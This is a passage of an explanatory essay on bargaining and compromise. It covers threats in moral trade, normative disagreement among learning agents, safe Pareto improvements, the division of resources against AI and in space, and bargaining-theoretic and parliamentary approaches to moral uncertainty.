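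Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) argues that threats could cancel the gains from moral trade, in which people with different moral views exchange what matters less to them for what matters more. For example, most people might want an ordinary good life in the Milky Way, while a utilitarian minority would be happy with the other galaxies, so both could get nearly everything they want. But someone who cares nothing about animals could threaten to mistreat them unless people who care about them hand over resources.

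Executed threats could do great damage even if they used few resources. Suppose that, on some moral view, a unit of resources spent on the worst things does 100 times as much harm as a unit spent on the best things does good. Executed threats that took up 1% of all resources would then outweigh all the good the other 99% could do. Threats can also do harm without being carried out, because people with better values may be less willing to threaten and could lose most of their resources to extortion. Forethought says it hasn't studied the problem in depth. Little public research exists, partly because writing about threats could make them more likely.

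### Different ideas of a fair deal

Talks can fail even when both sides want an agreement and neither makes threats, because they may follow different bargaining rules. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Riché and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two people who want to attend a concert together, one preferring Bach and the other Stravinsky. In the paper's version with unequal payoffs, Bach gives the largest total utility, Stravinsky gives the most to whoever does worse, and a coin toss between the two concerts gives the largest Nash product. If each person insists on a different reasonable rule, they may go to different concerts and both get nothing.

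The researchers tested the problem on small AI agents that learned by trial and error. In one game, two agents moved around a grid collecting coins. They could collect some coins only together, and each could collect certain others alone. Taking the joint coins produced the largest total but favoured one agent. A utilitarian rule required the agents always to take the joint coins, while an inequality-averse rule let the disadvantaged agent sometimes take its own. Each agent cooperated according to its rule and punished a partner that seemed to be cheating. The researchers trained agents separately and then paired them. A score of 1 meant the best possible result under either rule, and 0 meant complete failure.

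In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, pairs of utilitarian agents scored 0.82 and pairs of inequality-averse agents scored 0.95. When a utilitarian agent met an inequality-averse one, the score fell to 0.12, and agents sometimes punished a partner that was only following a different rule. Swapping which agent followed which rule raised the score to 0.92, probably because each agent's rule then favoured its partner and left them with no conflict.

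The researchers got better results with flexible agents, which accepted either rule and checked whether a partner was following the other rule before punishing that partner. A utilitarian agent paired with a flexible agent scored 0.69, and two flexible agents scored 0.91. But a flexible agent paired with a stubborn one ends up following the stubborn agent's rule, so a designer who expects others to build flexible agents has a reason to build a stubborn one.

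These agents were far simpler than today's language models, which seem to have a different weakness. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that language models bargained cautiously and accepted most offers, while humans made concessions out of a sense of fairness. In *From Chats to Markets* (2026), which covers 160 negotiation tasks between buyers and sellers, models reached agreements easily but often missed deals that were both efficient and even. Neither study pitted agents with conflicting fairness rules against each other. An agent that accepts most offers may rarely reach deadlock, but a stubborn opponent could exploit it.

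### Making failure less costly

The Center on Long-Term Risk now favours safe Pareto improvements, which don't require the parties to agree on what is fair. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the way the parties interact that leaves everyone at least as well off, whatever they would otherwise have done. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) explains the idea with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can dare or swerve.

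| Choices | Original utilities of A and B | Utilities after the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| A dares, B swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| A swerves, B dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

In their version, B can also concede, which gives A 8 and B 0. B would never concede in the original game, because swerving is always better for B, but a joint commitment can include it. The players first agree what each pair of answers will mean, and then each writes down "dare" or "swerve". If A writes "dare" and B writes "swerve", B concedes and A pays B 3, which leaves them with 5 and 3. If both write "dare", they draw lots, with a 5 in 12 chance of a real crash and a 7 in 12 chance that both swerve, which gives each an average of −2.

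Every original utility v has become 0.5v + 2.5. Since the zero and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, the players should make the same choices as before. They don't need to agree on who would have given way, and two players who each expected the other to swerve would both accept the change. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) applies the idea to agents that act through computer programs. When the original programs would clash, the modified programs replace the wasteful outcome with one that is better for both.

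The approach requires players who can make binding joint commitments and who expect each other to treat the new game like the old one. Some games have no safe improvement, though Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested 50,000 random games at each of seven sizes and found that allowing side payments made improvements much more common. Many games have several safe improvements, and choosing one is a new bargaining problem, with the original game as its disagreement point. Side payments tend to make that choice harder because they let the players contest how to split the gains. Two parties with different ideas of fairness could therefore still fail to agree on an improvement.

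### Those with no leverage

A safe Pareto improvement leaves each party's bargaining position unchanged, so it doesn't help those with no bargaining power. Forethought points out that chickens cannot organise or strike, and that people could design digital minds never to complain. If resources are divided according to power, the interests of such beings count only if a party with power cares about them, as Tomasik's animal welfarists do.

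Many humans could be in a similar position. Mohseni shows that if an AI can buy what it needs from any of several identical groups, they undercut one another until each gets only its disagreement utility. In one of his examples, 5% of the population controls the chips and other supplies that the AI depends on. This elite stays above its baseline without any alignment until the AI's independence passes 0.92. Everyone else needs an alignment of 0.81 to stay above their baseline when the AI's independence is 0.5. The gap arises because he assumes that the majority has less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict.

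The objection came up again in a July 2026 dispute over property in space. The AI Futures Project had published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario it recommends, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. In the epilogue, people can trade claims to galaxies, and differences in wealth from before advanced AI become permanent, though even the poorest are rich by today's standards. Critics replied that a galaxy's resources buy years of life, so the owner of 1,000 galaxies might live about 1,000 times as long as the owner of one, and that additional years lose value much more slowly than additional luxuries do. They added that people who expect a permanent division will grab what they can before it happens, even if doing so reduces safety.

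Nash's rule can't correct such a division if existing ownership is the disagreement point, because no owner has to accept a deal that leaves them worse off. One critic proposed banning the sale of the shares people receive, which would also block some trades that benefit both sides. The critic also proposed allocating only the nearest 1,000 light-years now and leaving the rest to later generations. But waiting may make people much harder to satisfy. Forethought notes that Nash bargaining today could give many people most of what they want using few resources, since they mainly want goods that they value much less as they get more of them. Once they are very rich, they may value each additional unit as much as the last.

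These proposals all assume that property rights will survive. The essay *on owning galaxies* calls that assumption a failure of imagination. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* explores whether superintelligent surveillance aboard every colonising probe could enforce such rights. Someone who owned one galaxy and could not defend it would depend entirely on that enforcement.

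## Bargaining among moral theories: the moral parliament

So far, the bargainers have been people, states and AI systems that want different things, but a single person who is unsure which moral theory is right can face a similar conflict. For example, a philanthropist with one budget may find it plausible both that animal suffering matters as much as human suffering and that it hardly matters. Some philosophers have suggested handling such cases as though the moral theories were negotiating with each other. Threats and broken promises matter much less here, because one decision-maker already controls the resources.

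The most popular answer among philosophers who study moral uncertainty is to maximise expected moral value, which they call expected choiceworthiness. One multiplies the value of an option under each theory by one's credence in that theory (the probability one assigns to its being true), and adds up the results. This requires a common unit of value for all the theories. It also allows a very improbable theory to determine the choice if the stakes are high enough under that theory. Following the theory one finds most probable avoids both problems, but the result depends on how one counts theories. Someone with 10% credence in egoism and 9% in each of ten variants of utilitarianism would have to act as an egoist, despite having 90% credence in utilitarianism overall.

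### Delegates and votes

Bostrom (2009) proposed an imaginary parliament in *Moral uncertainty*, a blog post describing joint work with Toby Ord. Each moral theory sends delegates in proportion to a person's credence in it. The delegates bargain over the issues and then vote, and the person does what the parliament decides. Someone with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in utilitarianism might give part of their income to research on existential risks and otherwise live selfishly.

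An ordinary vote would let 51 delegates out of 100 ignore the other 49. Bostrom's remedy is to have the delegates believe that each option's chance of being chosen equals its share of the votes, although the option with the most votes always wins. Suppose two groups each value their own favourite at 1, the other group's at 0, and a compromise at 0.7. If one group has 60 delegates, it expects 0.6 from a lottery between the favourites and the other group expects 0.4, so both prefer the compromise. If one group has 80 delegates, it expects 0.8 and would not support the compromise as a bloc. The groups might still trade some of their votes, but the proposal doesn't specify how such trades would end.

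Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, recommend the same voting device and apply it to a person choosing dinner. Of 100 delegates, 40 care only about human welfare and want the pork pie, which the diner would enjoy most. Another 30 also care about vertebrates and want linguine with clams. Ten care about all animals and want lentil curry, and 20 think eating pork is always wrong but would allow either of the other dishes. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would probably settle on the curry, because nobody strongly objects to it. However, 90 delegates have no strong objection to the linguine, and the other ten have little to offer them when dinner is the only decision. The outcome seems to depend on bargaining details that the proposal leaves open.

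A parliament's preferences can also be cyclic. Suppose three equally credible theories rank three options, from best to worst, as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. In pairwise votes, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one. Newberry and Ord call this a major theoretical defect, but they argue that some such defect is almost unavoidable in any method that prevents improbable theories with enormous stakes from dominating the decision.

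### Credences as bargaining weights

*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019 draft, published in 2024) replaces the voting with the Nash solution, weighted by one's credence in each theory. Each credence is the exponent on that theory's surplus, and the best option has the largest product of these weighted surpluses.

As in bargaining between people, this rule needs no common unit of value, because rescaling one theory's values doesn't change which option wins. The result also doesn't depend on how one counts theories. Two identical theories with credence 0.3 each have the same effect as one with credence 0.6, because x^0.3 × x^0.3 = x^0.6.

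The disagreement point is harder to settle. Between real parties, it depends on what would happen if the talks failed, but moral theories hold no talks. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several substitutes, including doing nothing, giving each theory a chance of dictating the choice equal to its credence, and combining the worst outcomes by each theory's standards. They find none of these uniquely compelling, yet the choice can determine the result, as in their example of a philanthropist with four grant applications:

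| Application | Value if all sentient animals count | Value if only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Local eradication of a disease that affects humans and some animals | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research that injects rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

The migraine research isn't a serious contender, but including it can change which application wins. If the philanthropist finds both theories equally credible and sets the disagreement point at each theory's worst outcome among the four applications, that point is (−50, 0). Cash then has a Nash product of 60 × 10 = 600, compared with 65 × 9 = 585 for disease eradication. Without the migraine application, the disagreement point is (10, 0), and disease eradication wins by 45 to 0.

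Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore suggest taking the worst outcomes only from options on the Pareto frontier, which excludes the migraine research. They also point out that some versions of expected-value maximisation have a similar problem. One version first rescales the theories so that the gap between the best and worst options is the same for each. With these figures, it also picks cash when the migraine research is included and disease eradication when it isn't, and the same restriction fixes this problem.

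### Splitting a budget

The two approaches differ more clearly when a donor can divide money between causes. Suppose a donor has 70% credence in a theory that favours fighting poverty and 30% in one that favours helping animals. Each theory values only its own cause, and each additional dollar does as much good as the last. If a fraction x goes to fighting poverty and the disagreement point is each theory's worst outcome, the donor should maximise x^0.7 × (1 − x)^0.3. The maximum is at x = 0.7, so 70% of the money goes to fighting poverty and 30% to helping animals.

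Maximizing expected value usually means giving the whole budget to one cause. If the theories' values are on the same scale and x is the share spent on poverty, the total is 0.7x + 0.3(1 − x), which is largest when poverty gets everything. If a unit of value on the animal theory counts three times as much, the total is 0.7x + 0.9(1 − x), which is largest when animals get everything. A split does as well as funding a single cause only if the two causes are exactly tied.

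But the weighted rule doesn't always divide money in proportion to credence. If the animal theory's value were √(1 − x), like B's utility in the first worked example, poverty would receive about 82% of the money.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also consider a case in which each of two theories has a favourite option and there is a compromise between them. The options' values under the two theories are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7). With the disagreement point at (0, 0), the Nash rule picks the compromise whenever p, the credence in the first theory, is between 0.3 and 0.7. Maximising expected value gives the same result if the numbers are on a common scale, since the compromise is worth 0.7 and the favourites are worth p and 1 − p. The two approaches differ outside that range. At 80% credence in the first theory, maximising expected value picks that theory's favourite, which is worth nothing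 on the second theory. The Nash rule instead gives the favourite a one-third chance and the compromise a two-thirds chance, for an expected value of 0.8 on the first theory and about 0.47 on the second.

Newberry and Ord would like a parliament to be able to find compromises that maximising expected value can never select. In their example, each of two options is excellent on one theory and barely acceptable on the other, and a modest middle option might seem more appropriate than either. But suppose the middle option is worth 0.4 on both theories. At even credences, a coin toss between the extremes is worth 0.5 on each, so delegates who care about expected value would choose the toss, and the Nash rule would also select it. To favour the modest option, a parliament would need another reason to avoid gambling between extremes.

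### Lotteries and bundled choices

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt make a related objection to the Nash rule's apparent support for splitting a budget. The donor could give 70% of the money to poverty and 30% to animals, or hold a lottery with a 70% chance that poverty gets everything and a 30% chance that animals do. Both plans have expected values of 0.7 and 0.3 on the two theories, so the rule ranks them equally. It protects the donor against being wrong about which theory is true, but not against ordinary chance. Most people who want to split their donations would probably be less happy with the lottery.

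A second objection concerns how much one decides at once. In one of their examples, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give a fixed sum either to reducing the risk of human extinction or to helping homeless people. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. The utilitarian theory slightly favours killing one and strongly favours reducing extinction risk. The common-sense theory slightly favours helping the homeless and is strongly against killing. The table gives the utilitarian value first:

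| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | (10, −10) | (9, 9) |
| Help homeless people | (−9, −9) | (−10, 10) |

If Jenny treats the choices separately, under the Nash rule she tosses a fair coin for each. The four combinations are then equally likely, and the average result is (0, 0). If she treats them together, under the same rule she lets two die and reduces extinction risk, for a result of (9, 9). Each theory's preferred option is chosen on the issue that matters more under that theory. Maximizing expected value gives the same result whether she treats the choices separately or together, as long as the two issues can be valued separately under both theories.

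Planning a whole life at once would avoid the problem, but nobody can do this. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) reply that the options should be the plans a person is able to decide on now. Jenny can easily choose among four combinations, so she should treat them together. This gives the right answer in her case, but two people with the same moral beliefs, facing the same choices, could get different advice because one can plan further ahead.

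### Improbable theories with high stakes

The Nash rule limits the influence of improbable theories better than maximizing expected value does, though not completely. Suppose a person has 99% credence in an ordinary moral theory and 1% in one that puts enormous value on a strange project. If there are only two options and the disagreement point is each theory's worst outcome, the rule gives the project a 1% chance. That chance stays the same even if the second theory values the project a trillion times more, whereas maximizing expected value would recommend the project outright once that value was high enough.

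The project can win if the disagreement point is different. Suppose the ordinary theory values the ordinary option at 1, the project at 0 and disagreement at −200, while the other theory values the project at 1 and both the ordinary option and disagreement at 0. If λ is the probability of choosing the ordinary option, the Nash product is (200 + λ)^0.99 × (1 − λ)^0.01, which is largest at λ = 0. The project is then chosen with certainty, despite 99% credence in the theory that opposes it, because that theory has so much to lose from disagreement that its bargaining position is weak. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give a general condition for when this happens, and say it is unclear how often real cases meet it.

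They also leave open whether such results are a mistake. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, argues that they are by comparing two choices. The first is between saving one life for certain and taking a one-in-a-million chance of saving a billion. The second is between saving one life and converting someone to a religion that has a one-in-a-million chance of being true and that, if true, makes the conversion worth a billion lives. The calculation is the same, but Plant finds the long shot reasonable only in the first choice, because in the second the payoff may have no value. Those who think that moral and factual uncertainty call for the same treatment will not accept this distinction, and Plant offers it mainly as an intuition.

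In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively preferred maximising expected value after rescaling the theories. This approach avoids the problem with bundled choices and needs no independent standard for comparing theories, so the Nash rule loses one of its main advantages. They thought the best case for bargaining was its resistance to improbable theories. The 2024 published version is more neutral. As Kaczmarek and colleagues quote it, the bargaining approach is not obviously superior to maximising expected value, but "neither is it clearly inferior".

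### A budget for each theory

Plant is more favourable to bargaining and tentatively prefers it to maximising expected value. In Plant's version, each theory has a representative who controls a share of the person's money and time in proportion to the person's credence in that theory. The representatives can spend their shares separately or make deals. Someone with 60% credence in a theory that prioritises existential risks and 40% in one that prioritises global poverty would divide donations 60-40.

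Kaczmarek and colleagues develop this into a formal theory in which the disagreement point is what would happen if each representative spent its own share. This gives the disagreement point a clear meaning, at least for money, and helps answer the lottery objection, because the representatives would have no reason to give up the split for a lottery of equal expected value. But the theory assumes that credence should determine ownership, which is close to what a defence of proportional giving would need to prove.

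The representatives can gain from trade when their projects conflict. Suppose one theory favours more births and the other favours fewer. If f, c and m are the fractions of a budget spent on fertility, contraception and malaria prevention, the first theory values the allocation at 10f − 10c + 3m and the second at −10f + 10c + 3m. If each theory spends half the budget on its own project, the projects cancel out and both theories get 0. Spending the whole budget on malaria prevention gives both 3, and the Nash rule selects this allocation.

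Plant suggests that the representatives might not make a deal if one share were much larger than the other. But they could still redirect the money they would otherwise spend cancelling out each other's efforts. With an 80-20 division, spending separately has a value of 6 under the theory favouring births and −6 under the other. The equal-weight Nash rule that Kaczmarek and colleagues use would put about 56% into fertility and 44% into malaria prevention, raising the values to about 6.9 and −4.3.

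Choices that can't be divided are harder. Suppose someone has 10% credence in a theory that requires pushing a man in front of a trolley to save two others, and 90% in one that forbids it. No deal would benefit both sides, so a lottery that gives each theory a chance equal to its credence would mean a 10% chance of pushing him. Kaczmarek and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether this is acceptable. As an alternative, they propose letting the representatives bargain as if there will be a lottery and then choosing the most probable option, much as Bostrom's parliament does.

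Plant also admits that internal bargaining has trouble explaining why anyone should study ethics. Each representative is already certain of its own theory and will oppose research likely to reduce its share. Even if the research is equally likely to raise or lower that share, a representative that values money linearly gains nothing from it on average and would not want to pay for it. Yet a person who is uncertain about morality seems to have good reason to learn more. Plant suggests adding undecided representatives but does not work out how they would bargain.

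### Long-term resources and AI

Few authors have applied these methods to the division of long-term resources or to the values of an AI system. Bostrom, Newberry and Ord, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mainly discuss what an individual should do, and none of them proposes a parliament for an AI.

Plant comes closest, with an argument about longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is the moral priority. The future could contain so many people that maximising expected value may require a donor to focus on it even if they have little credence in the moral theories that support longtermism. Under internal bargaining, a donor with 10% credence in those theories would give longtermist causes roughly a tenth of the budget, unless the theories' representatives agreed on a better deal. Plant applies this argument to what donors should fund today, not to how people should divide the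 resources of the far future.
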